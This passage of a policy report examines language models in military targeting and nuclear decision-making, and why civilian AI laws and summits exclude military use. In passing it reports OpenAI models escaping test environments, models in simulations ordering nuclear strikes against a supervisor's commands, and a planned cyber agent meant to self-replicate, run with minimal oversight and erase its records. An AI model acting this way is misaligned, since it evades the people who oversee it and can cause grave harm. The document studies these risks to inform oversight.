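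Both documents can be accurate, because a kill chain has many steps besides selecting a target and firing. Agents could gather the evidence, rank candidate targets, propose the weapon and assess the damage while a person still makes the formal choice. How much judgment that person exercises depends on what the agents have already done.

### Four ways to use a model in a strike

Consider a commander who suspects that an enemy is storing missiles in a building in a town. The commander's staff could use a language model in any of these ways:

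| Set-up | What the person decides | Where Directive 3000.09 applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model summarises reports about the building | Whether it is a target and whether to strike | Not to the summary; only to a weapon system used later |
| A model ranks the building among other possible targets | Which targets to strike | To the ranking, if it is part of a weapon system; no senior review while a person selects the target |
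| An agent orders more surveillance of the building | Whether to strike, using evidence the agent sought | Not to the surveillance, if it uses unarmed drones or satellites |
| An agent passes the task to a weapon | Either each target or only the limits of the attack | To the whole system; senior review of most systems if the agent selects the target |

International humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do what is feasible to verify that the target is military, whatever software they use. It does not specify how many of the underlying reports an officer must read.

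A model that only summarises reports can still mislead a commander by leaving something out. If one of sixty reports mentions that a clinic moved into the target building last week, and the summary omits it, even a careful commander will decide without the most important fact. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, found that Microsoft's Copilot summarised a mission report well but gave different suggestions on different days for no apparent reason. Copilot ran on a 2023 model, and current models are much better, but a unit would still need to test what its summaries omit.

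Some intelligence may now reach commanders without anyone reading it first. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that supplied Maven's vision models, said the system would begin sending out "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to SoylentNews (2026). Nobody would then be able to notice a missing clinic before the commander acted.

A ranking affects the decision more directly. If there are 1,000 candidate buildings and enough aircraft to strike 200, an officer who works down the list will never reach most of them, so the model's ranking in effect determines which buildings are not struck that day. Human judgment would require at least that the officer can see why a building ranks where it does and has the time and authority to remove it from the list.

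Existing rules probably handle the surveillance agent worst, because it acts before anybody has made a decision and the directive exempts unarmed platforms. The agent might send a drone to look for missile crates and find them, but never check the back entrance, where families come to shelter. The officer would then receive accurate evidence of the crates without learning that families might be inside. It would be better if the officer set the questions in advance, such as who is in the building and when somebody last looked, and the system withheld its recommendation until it had an answer to each.

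The directive applies most fully when an agent passes tasks to weapons. In software, a semi-autonomous system may differ from an autonomous one only by a setting that makes the agent wait for a person's approval. Reviewers should check who can change that setting. A system that treated ten minutes of silence from an officer as consent would also be autonomous under the directive's definition, even if its designers called the officer a supervisor.

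### Seven minutes for a recommendation

Take a headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day and has ten reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift without a break:

10 reviewers × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 7,200 minutes

7,200 minutes ÷ 1,000 recommendations = 7.2 minutes each

If each recommendation rests on 40 agent steps, such as a database search or a request for a new image, a reviewer checking every step would have about 11 seconds for each.

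In seven minutes an officer can compare the coordinates with the picture, look at the list of protected sites and ask one or two questions. Nobody could retrace forty steps in that time, let alone open the original reports. Approval would then mean only that the officer saw nothing wrong in what the system displayed, which is much weaker than a judgment that the building was a lawful target.

These illustrative numbers are not extreme. Whitworth said in March that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). If a headquarters ran it at that rate all day, the same ten reviewers would have 18 seconds for each recommendation, and the headquarters would need 240 reviewers to give each one 7.2 minutes again. Whitworth was describing the system's capacity, and nothing suggests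 that any command has asked its staff to review that many.

A long chain of steps also leaves more room for mistakes. If every step is right 99.9 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is

0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96

About 39 of the day's 1,000 recommendations would then contain an error. If the agent got each step right 99 percent of the time, about 330 would. Many of these errors would be trivial, and an agent can sometimes catch its own mistakes. But some would matter, and the reviewers would have to find them among hundreds of sound recommendations.

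### How models and reviewers go wrong

The best data on how language models choose targets come from *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), which simulated international crises. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations and chose actions over many turns, in 90 simulations set in three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.90.

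The models also accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on. Drinkall scored the strikes by their likely civilian casualties, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This matters for agents because a test of a single decision would not detect a tendency that develops over a long task.

The results are a poor guide to what Claude did in Iran. The study tested public versions of models that are now old, with no officer to reject their choices, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a military version would behave. A comparison with staff officers in the same scenarios would also help. Still, the gap between Llama and Gemini shows that the choice of model can affect the risk to civilians. That is a reason to repeat such a test for each new model, though the Pentagon's 30-day target leaves little time to do so.

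There is less direct evidence about the reviewers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive trust in AI as one reason failures go unnoticed, such as when commanders defer to faulty planning advice. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* warns of a growing danger that people "may rely too much on the system". Both concerns are plausible, but neither source measures how often officers reviewing real targets approve a bad recommendation.

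The worked example suggests why over-reliance would be hard to notice. Each reviewer sees 100 recommendations a day, of which about four contain an error. An officer who approved everything without looking would be right about 96 percent of the time and would finish sooner than one who checked each recommendation. No one could tell the two apart from the daily figures, and months might pass before anyone traced the consequences of a mistake back to the approval.

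Frequent updates make it even harder for reviewers to know when to doubt a model's output. After several weeks with one model, an officer may learn that it confuses fuel trucks with missile launchers. A new version may fix that and introduce a different mistake, which the officer will then have to learn to spot.

Agents can also do things that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from their test environments. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the alarm that such incidents caused among governments and technology companies. Reviewing an agent's recommendation is therefore not enough for a military, because a person who sees only the final recommendation cannot stop any unauthorised steps the agent takes before making it.

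### The case for speed

Without a language model, the work often falls to a tired analyst with too much to read. CSIS notes that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones collected footage that nobody watched. Human judgment could not protect civilians who appeared only in that footage.

Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and only 3 percent analysing it. On that estimate, an analyst who worked on a target for four hours spent 7.2 minutes on analysis, the same time each reviewer has in the example. If software assembles the data reliably, the reviewer may be no worse off than the analyst was. However, a reviewer who receives a finished file does not learn which picture is out of date or which informant is unreliable, as an analyst would while gathering the evidence.

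CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without a loss of rigour. Its most striking evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This shows a large gain in productivity, but it is weaker evidence about rigour because the published comparison omits how many wrong targets each group picked.

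A commander can use the time AI saves to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. CSIS says there were ten times as many strikes on the first day in Iran as would have been possible before Maven, so at least some of the saved time went into more strikes. There can be good military reasons for this, such as destroying launchers quickly, which may prevent them from firing at a city. But whether AI makes war more careful depends on commanders' orders about how to use the extra capacity, which they can give with or without a better model.

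A second model could also help reviewers by searching the same data for reasons not to strike, such as a school timetable or a recent delivery of medical supplies. It should preferably come from a different developer, because two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

### Limits, logs and pauses

People can stay in charge of an agent by limiting its authority at first and expanding it as the agent proves reliable. The US Army's cyber command says it does this with agents that help run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that his staff decide task by task whether an agent may act alone, and that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command treats each agent like a newly trained human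 operator and says that none has strayed so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

This approach is sensible for tasks that agents perform often and whose results people can check. It is less useful for strikes, where errors are rare and evidence of them may be buried under rubble. Correctly sorting 10,000 network alerts is also weak evidence that an agent can recognise a hospital.

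The same command is planning ECHOTRIBBLE, an agent that would leave people much less to check. According to project documents that The Intercept obtained, it would enter an enemy's network, copy itself to nearby devices, disable its target and then erase itself. Help Net Security reports that, according to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". Operators could set in advance what it may attack, but an agent that contacts them as little as possible can't wait for approval at each step. It may also erase its records along with itself. It is not known whether a working version exists. Like other cyber tools, it would fall outside Directive 3000.09.

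*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Solomon, proposes a stricter system for strikes and crisis planning. A language model could not nominate or prioritise targets independently. An officer of at least lieutenant colonel's rank, or a civilian equivalent, would have to approve each output before use and record the prompt, the output and a short justification. Independent assessors would audit the models, and an oversight committee would keep the records for at least five years.

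Requiring a named officer would make it harder for a command to blame the software. But if the requirement applied to all 1,000 recommendations, officers would have to write each justification within the same 7.2 minutes, and the texts would soon look alike. The log should also cover more than the prompt and the output. In the building example, the agent's mistake was never looking at the back entrance, and only a record of its forty steps would reveal that. Solomon would hold the approving officer legally and ethically responsible for the outcome, but some of that responsibility should fall on whoever set the number of reviewers and the pace.

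Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any system that depends on AI to help decide or advise on the use of lethal force, even if a person makes the final decision. This would bring target ranking under review, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not do. The criterion may be too broad. Their list of relevant systems includes ChatBIT, the Chinese model that answers questions about military intelligence, and a similar criterion in the United States could cover many of the AI assistants on officers' computers.

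Human approval could be required only before irreversible steps. The system could rank targets and collect images freely, but would have to stop before it released a weapon, deleted data on a foreign network or sent coordinates to an ally. The time for review could depend on the target. If 900 of the 1,000 recommendations concerned isolated military equipment and took two minutes each, the ten reviewers would have 54 minutes for each of the other 100, such as buildings in towns. A person or a fixed rule should sort the two groups, because a model that mistook a clinic for a depot would also assign it the shorter review.

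Pausing for a second opinion is sometimes too slow. A mobile launcher may move within ten minutes, and a base under missile attack can't wait. But most buildings will still be there in an hour, so an exception for urgent defence need not apply to every strike.

None of these measures would show whether the reviewers are exercising judgment. A military could test this by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows to be wrong, with the link to any weapon disabled, and counting how many reviewers reject it. Airport security services test their staff this way by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. The January memorandum already orders officials to report monthly on how fast they deploy AI, and they could report the rejection rate as well.

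## Keeping language models out of decisions to use nuclear weapons

A president who believes a false report of a nuclear attack could kill millions of people, far more than an officer who approves a strike on the wrong building. Governments have been more willing to promise human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons than over other military uses of AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of these decisions. But a president who makes the decision personally still depends on warnings, assessments and options that somebody else has prepared, and most of the promises do not cover that preparation.

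### The promises and their wording

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made one of the broadest promises, to keep "human control and involvement" in every step critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise appears in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper does not mention AI and presents the promise as long-standing policy. The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to the work that staff do before a leader decides.

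Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on November 16, 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, Dawn reported.

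Congress added its own text five weeks later, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Biden signed the act on December 23, 2024, after votes of 281 to 140 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. Section 1638 is headed "Sense of Congress", a label Congress normally gives to non-binding opinions. The entry *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes it as a statement of US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter the validation of messages from commanders, and that the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions". In other words, a launch cannot follow merely because nobody stopped it. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop Section 1638, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons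 in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The UN General Assembly went further on December 1, 2025, the same day it passed its resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded "human control and oversight" of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons", including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The nonbinding resolution passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

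No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The preamble quotes promises that several of these states had made, repeating the sentence from Lima and the phrase about "informing and executing" decisions. It attributes that phrase only to France and Britain, although the United States also signed the 2022 paper. The omission raises some doubt about whether the Trump administration still stands by the phrase.

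The three Western governments said they could not support a text that ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Russia argued that the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few risks and overlooked differences in how states run these systems and disclose information about them. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected more broadly to the companion resolution on military AI because it feared the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

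Under these explanations, the promise about the final decision could still be sincere. China and the United States accept human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but would not endorse a text about the whole system that leads to that decision.

### From a sensor to the president

Suppose satellites detect the heat of three rockets near a rival's missile base, two days after the rival announced a test flight. A language model combines the satellite report with radar tracks and recent intelligence, but its search does not find the announcement. It drafts an assessment that an attack is probably under way.

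A second model turns existing war plans into three response options, none of which is to wait for more radar data. An adviser asks it which option would save the most of the country's own missiles, then repeats the answer to the president. The president, who has ten minutes to decide, chooses that option and confirms it. An officer sends the coded order, perhaps with software that formats it for each submarine and missile base.

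A person decided to use nuclear weapons, but models shaped almost everything that person knew. The table shows which steps each text appears to cover, either by requiring human control or, in the case of a draft from the US Senate, by keeping AI out of them.

| Step | 2022 statement | Biden and Xi, 2024 | US act for fiscal 2025 | General Assembly, 2025 | Senate draft, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
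| Combining sensor and intelligence reports | Yes, if critical | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drafting the assessment | Yes, if critical | No | No | Yes | No |
| Generating options | Yes, if critical | No | No | Yes | No |
| Advising the president | Yes, if critical | No | No | Probably | Unclear |
| Deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transmitting the order | Yes, if critical | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

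Three of the five texts cover only the last steps of a decision to use nuclear weapons. The two that also cover earlier steps are a political statement and a recommendation that every nuclear-armed state declined to support.

Even those two do not exclude language models. An officer who read the mistaken assessment and approved it would arguably provide the "human control and involvement" that the 2022 statement requires. With only minutes to act, the officer would also be likely to rely too much on the machine. Human control would be more meaningful if the officer had to look at the original sensor reports before passing on the assessment.

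### What the Senate's ban would cover

A stricter rule in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Members of both parties, including Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, had sought such a ban in 2023. If Congress enacts the rule, a future president would find it harder to drop than a joint statement with China.

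Lawyers could still disagree about whether anyone in the example broke this rule. If the rule only bars AI from making the decision, nobody broke it. If it also bars AI from contributing to the decision, the adviser who repeated the model's answer broke it.

The narrower reading seems more likely. On June 2, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, and the committee left that ban out. If "decision" already covered everything that influences the president, her ban would add little.

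Gillibrand's proposal matters because planners can choose targets long before a crisis. A model might read years of satellite reports and move a factory from the bottom of a target list to the top. A president who later chose a prepared option that included the factory would have no time to ask how it got there. A ban on AI in targeting would prevent this. But depending on how Congress defined targeting, the ban could also forbid software that warns planners when fallout would reach a city.

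A ban on using language models for targeting would not prevent the mistake in the example, where every target could be correct even though the reported attack was not real. To prevent that mistake, a rule would have to cover the warning assessment.

The committee's wording also omits nuclear threats and alerts. A model could advise the president to put bombers on alert or threaten a strike before anyone had decided to launch. A rival might see the bombers move, conclude that an attack was coming and prepare to strike first.

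### Models in simulated crises

An influential 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, tested how language models choose in imaginary crises. The models played invented nations that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Better reasoning did not remove the risk in a 2025 experiment on 12 newer models, including GPT-4o and o1. That experiment found nuclear strikes that went against a supervisor's commands, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

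In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces in a region rather than an enemy's homeland, appeared in 95 percent of the games. Claude never reached full nuclear war, and Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. The opponent saw the more extreme action but wasn't told that it was unintended.

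No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats and attacks, that had an observable response, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. This is worrying because a real missile attack would also impose a deadline. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one involving fear of a first strike, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

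*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how the wording of a question affects models' advice on using nuclear weapons. It asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, and gave each model every version of the question 30 times. Touchent described the task as an academic game because several models, Claude Sonnet especially, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

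When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the question in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Telling it to reason in English more than doubled the original 40 percent rate, although the crisis was the same. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

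Jensen and colleagues used a larger set of questions and found much more restraint. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version of the scenarios five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The Senate's ban would cover nuclear use but not nuclear threats, which were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

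The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model's five runs were split between nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of responses for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

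### One model in three experiments

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare them.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis and try to win | 64 percent of games (tactical use or more) |
| Touchent | Make the last move against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93 to 100 percent of runs |
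| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2 percent of responses |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Payne counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and an average game had about 16 turns. If a model had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use on each turn, independent of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

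That is still less than half of 64 percent, so the set-up must matter too. Payne's rules gave territory to the side that acted more forcefully, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that always showed restraint would probably lose. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians. Jensen and colleagues did not reward escalation, but their format left out ordinary steps such as consulting allies or asking for more information.

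None of these set-ups closely resembles a model advising a real president. A defence version might have different training, classified documents and instructions from lawyers, and human advisers would argue with it. The studies therefore cannot show how likely a model would be to push a government towards nuclear war. They also lack results from human players in the same scenarios, so they do not show whether the models are more dangerous than a general or a minister. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated US-China conflict without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

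The experiments are better evidence about reliability. An adviser may have good reasons to change its recommendation because of a deadline, but not because its private notes are in a different language. A government can use such tests to reject a model or to find that a new version has become less stable. It should not take a good result as permission to use the model in a crisis, because GPT-5.2 looked restrained in Jensen's test and in most of Payne's open-ended games.

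A ban need not cover research simulations. Payne proposes that researchers have models play through thousands of simulated crises and look for dangerous patterns. This could help officials write better plans for talking to an adversary, as long as nobody treats the model's choices as a prediction of what the adversary will do.

### AI in warning and communications

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning can point to the failures of older warning systems. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for rocket engines and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Software trained to recognise unusual reflections might have caught the error before he had to make that judgement. AI could also compare sensor data faster than a person can, which would leave a president more time to think. It could also find damaged communication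 links and route messages around them.

Critics can cite the same episode, because Petrov prevented a possible disaster by doubting the machine. RSIS adds that there is little nuclear command data for training or testing a model, and that a system that performs well in simulations may fail in operation.

The required tests would be enormous. Suppose a warning system examines 1,000 unusual events a year and officials will tolerate one false report of an attack per century. The system may then be wrong about only one event in 100,000. To be 95 percent confident that it meets this standard, testers would need about 300,000 realistic events without a single false alarm, because

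0.99999³⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Designers can reduce the danger by requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm each alarm. But a language model that merges both sensors' reports into one paragraph could undo some of that protection, since an officer would no longer see clearly when the reports conflicted.

An adversary could also try to deceive the system. Klare notes warnings, including from former military officials, that false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decision-making. A language model that reads intelligence reports could give an adversary another way to do this, by planting a document that the model later quotes as evidence.

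These objections apply more strongly to language models than to single-purpose programs. Officers can check a program that only classifies heat signatures by comparing its output with the raw signal, but a language model that writes an assessment can leave out a fact in ways nobody thought to test. Most of the benefits that supporters describe for warning and communications come from single-purpose programs. Governments could keep those benefits while excluding language models from warning assessments, response options and advice to the president.

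The exclusion would slow staff down somewhat when they summarise many reports. It would also be difficult to apply completely, because staff across the Pentagon already use language models. An analyst at another command might use one to summarise a rival's military exercise, and the summary might later reach the nuclear warning centre. A practical rule would require staff to label such text and have someone read the original reports before anyone relied on it.

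### Whether outsiders could check

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, so an arms control agreement on such models could not realistically be enforced. This is a strong objection to an agreement that permits only "safe" models. Enforcing a ban on language models at certain steps in the decision to use nuclear weapons would not require predicting the models' behaviour, but inspectors would still have to find out where models were being used.

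States can use satellites to count a rival's missile silos, but not to check what software its command computers run. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival inspect those computers, since the inspection could reveal how to attack them. Even if one did, its technicians could install a different model after the inspectors left.

Outsiders could not directly check the narrow promise either. Nobody in Beijing can watch an American president decide, or learn whether the president simply accepted a model's recommendation. A wider exclusion might be slightly easier to monitor, because building a model into a warning system involves contracts, engineers and training courses that could leave traces. Foreign intelligence services might find some of these traces, but finding none would not prove that the system had no model in it.

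Domestic checks are more realistic. Legislators or auditors with security clearances could ask which models a command uses, at which steps, and what happens when two sensors give conflicting readings. Their findings would give other countries limited reassurance but could alert the government's own leaders to a violation, and those leaders also have reason to fear a false alarm.

The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) suggests that nuclear-armed states disclose more about their "fail-safe" reviews, which examine the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear forces. Britain could tell its Parliament more, and the three Western nuclear states could submit a joint paper under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that paper, they could say whether language models may draft warning assessments or response options without revealing technical secrets. The network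 also proposes that Britain raise fail-safe measures with the other four nuclear states the treaty recognises, including Russia and China. If those talks covered AI, they would answer Russia's complaint that the nuclear states had not discussed the subject among themselves first.

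## Why AI safety summits and civilian AI laws leave out military use

Governments treat AI in nuclear command as a question of arms control. Since 2023, summits, new UN bodies and European law have separately addressed the dangers of frontier models themselves. Armed forces now buy the same models, but most of the resulting texts exclude military use or do not mention it. As Pearson puts it, wider AI governance has "largely sidestepped the military domain".

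Military AI and AI safety have had separate summits from the start. According to SIPRI, governments created both the REAIM summits on military AI and the AI Safety Summit in 2023.

### From Bletchley to India

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists two main risks for the agenda: people misusing frontier models and people losing control of them. On misuse, Britain wanted countries to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors", which covers a criminal who plans a cyberattack with a model but not a government that does the same.

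In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States, China, Israel and Ukraine, expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration does not mention or exclude armed forces, so this responsibility could in principle extend to a model that a developer supplies to a defence ministry.

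On the second day of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies to test new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks" (UK government, 2023). The concern was how a model might threaten a country's security, and nobody promised to test what the country's own forces might do with one.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 went further on risk. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. They also promised to publish safety frameworks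 that consider a model's capabilities, safeguards and "deployment contexts", according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

The companies' pledge has no exception for military customers. A company that supplies a defence edition is deploying a frontier model, so on a plain reading it should assess that edition too. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and the pledge is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it.

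Defense Priorities, an American think tank, complained that governments at the Seoul summit had ignored "the elephant in the room" by leaving out military applications. It cited Lavender, an Israeli program that journalists say scores people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender is not known to be a general-purpose model, so a summit on frontier AI was not the obvious place to discuss it. The complaint is stronger now that Claude runs inside an American targeting system.

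When France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, it widened the agenda and put less emphasis on the risks of advanced models. Bruun and colleagues report that some participants regretted the lack of a clear opportunity for companies to follow up on their Seoul commitments. Sixty-two states, including China, signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. On the same day, states adopted a Paris declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons. The summit therefore covered military AI, but in a separate text from the final declaration.

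India hosted the following summit in February 2026, the same month that the REAIM governments met in Spain.

### The clauses that draw the line

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) explicitly limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain". The panel apparently could not study how often language models leave important facts out of an army's intelligence reports, although it could study the same problem in a hospital's patient summaries.

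The exclusion widened during the negotiations. In the second revision of the United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military domain" described only an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The third revision applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the final text extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

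The UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI has the reverse limit. It "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", but covers the whole life of "capabilities applied in the military domain", starting before their design. Neither resolution fits a general-purpose model well. A developer may finish training one before any ministry has shown interest, so the training looks civilian at the time and becomes part of a military life cycle only when an army buys the model.

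The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. SecurityWeek quotes the convention as stating that "matters relating to national defense do not fall within the scope". A state also "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security, but may do so voluntarily.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) notes that international law still applies to armies and intelligence services despite these exclusions, and that security work that interferes with human rights must be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers ordinary policing, and it covers dual-use systems when the state intends them for purposes other than national security.

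Critics think the security clause is still too broad. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", and SecurityWeek warns that in tense times a government can connect almost anything to national security. The EU has been cautious even about discussing the subject. According to a text on EU Monitor, the European Commission should take no position on national security activities when the convention's members meet.

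### The reasons for leaving armies out

Some of the organisations had little choice about leaving out military use. The Council of Europe took its defence exclusion from its founding statute. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act cites that rule to justify the Act's military exclusion, along with the special character of European defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

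The limits that the EU treaties place on the Union's defence powers are a good reason for it not to regulate how armed forces use AI models. They are a weaker reason to exempt the companies that sell those models, yet the AI Act excludes military systems "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The treaties also cannot explain why national parliaments have not regulated their own armies' use of AI, since they are free to do so.

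A civilian agenda also attracts more governments. The General Assembly created the UN panel and Dialogue without a vote, whereas five states voted against its 2025 resolution on military AI. Eleven non-member states, including the United States and Israel, joined the Council of Europe's negotiations as observers. Britain limited Bletchley to around 100 participants and a narrow subject, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* described the result as a substantive contribution to AI governance.

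The United States stayed away from the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue in September 2025, even though the process left out military use. Bruun and colleagues report that the day before the launch, the United States told the Security Council that centralised control and global governance would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A regulator that asks a hospital for a faulty AI-written summary may also need to see the patient's file, which it can protect. If an army answered the same request, it could reveal which phones it intercepts. A ministry would probably refuse to send such material to an EU office or a UN panel with members from rival countries, but it could let a national inspector with a security clearance see it.

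Military AI has its own forums, which governments can also cite as a reason to leave it out of safety summits and civilian laws. But those forums have mostly worked on autonomous weapons and have not covered general-purpose models in any detail, so their existence only partly justifies the omission.

Governments separate civilian and military AI much less when they promote AI than when they regulate it. The European Commission's 2025 strategy for spreading AI through the economy lists defence as one of 11 priority sectors, which Bruun and colleagues call a departure from the EU's usual approach. The American AI Action Plan of the same year covers research and data centres, and tells the armed forces to "aggressively adopt AI".

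### One model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a developer sells a language model throughout the EU. A hospital uses it to summarise patient files. A defence ministry buys the same model and builds a system that ranks possible targets. Two years later the police borrow the ministry's system and use it to rank suspects in a series of robberies.

| Step | Position under the EU AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| The developer sells the model | Model duties apply |
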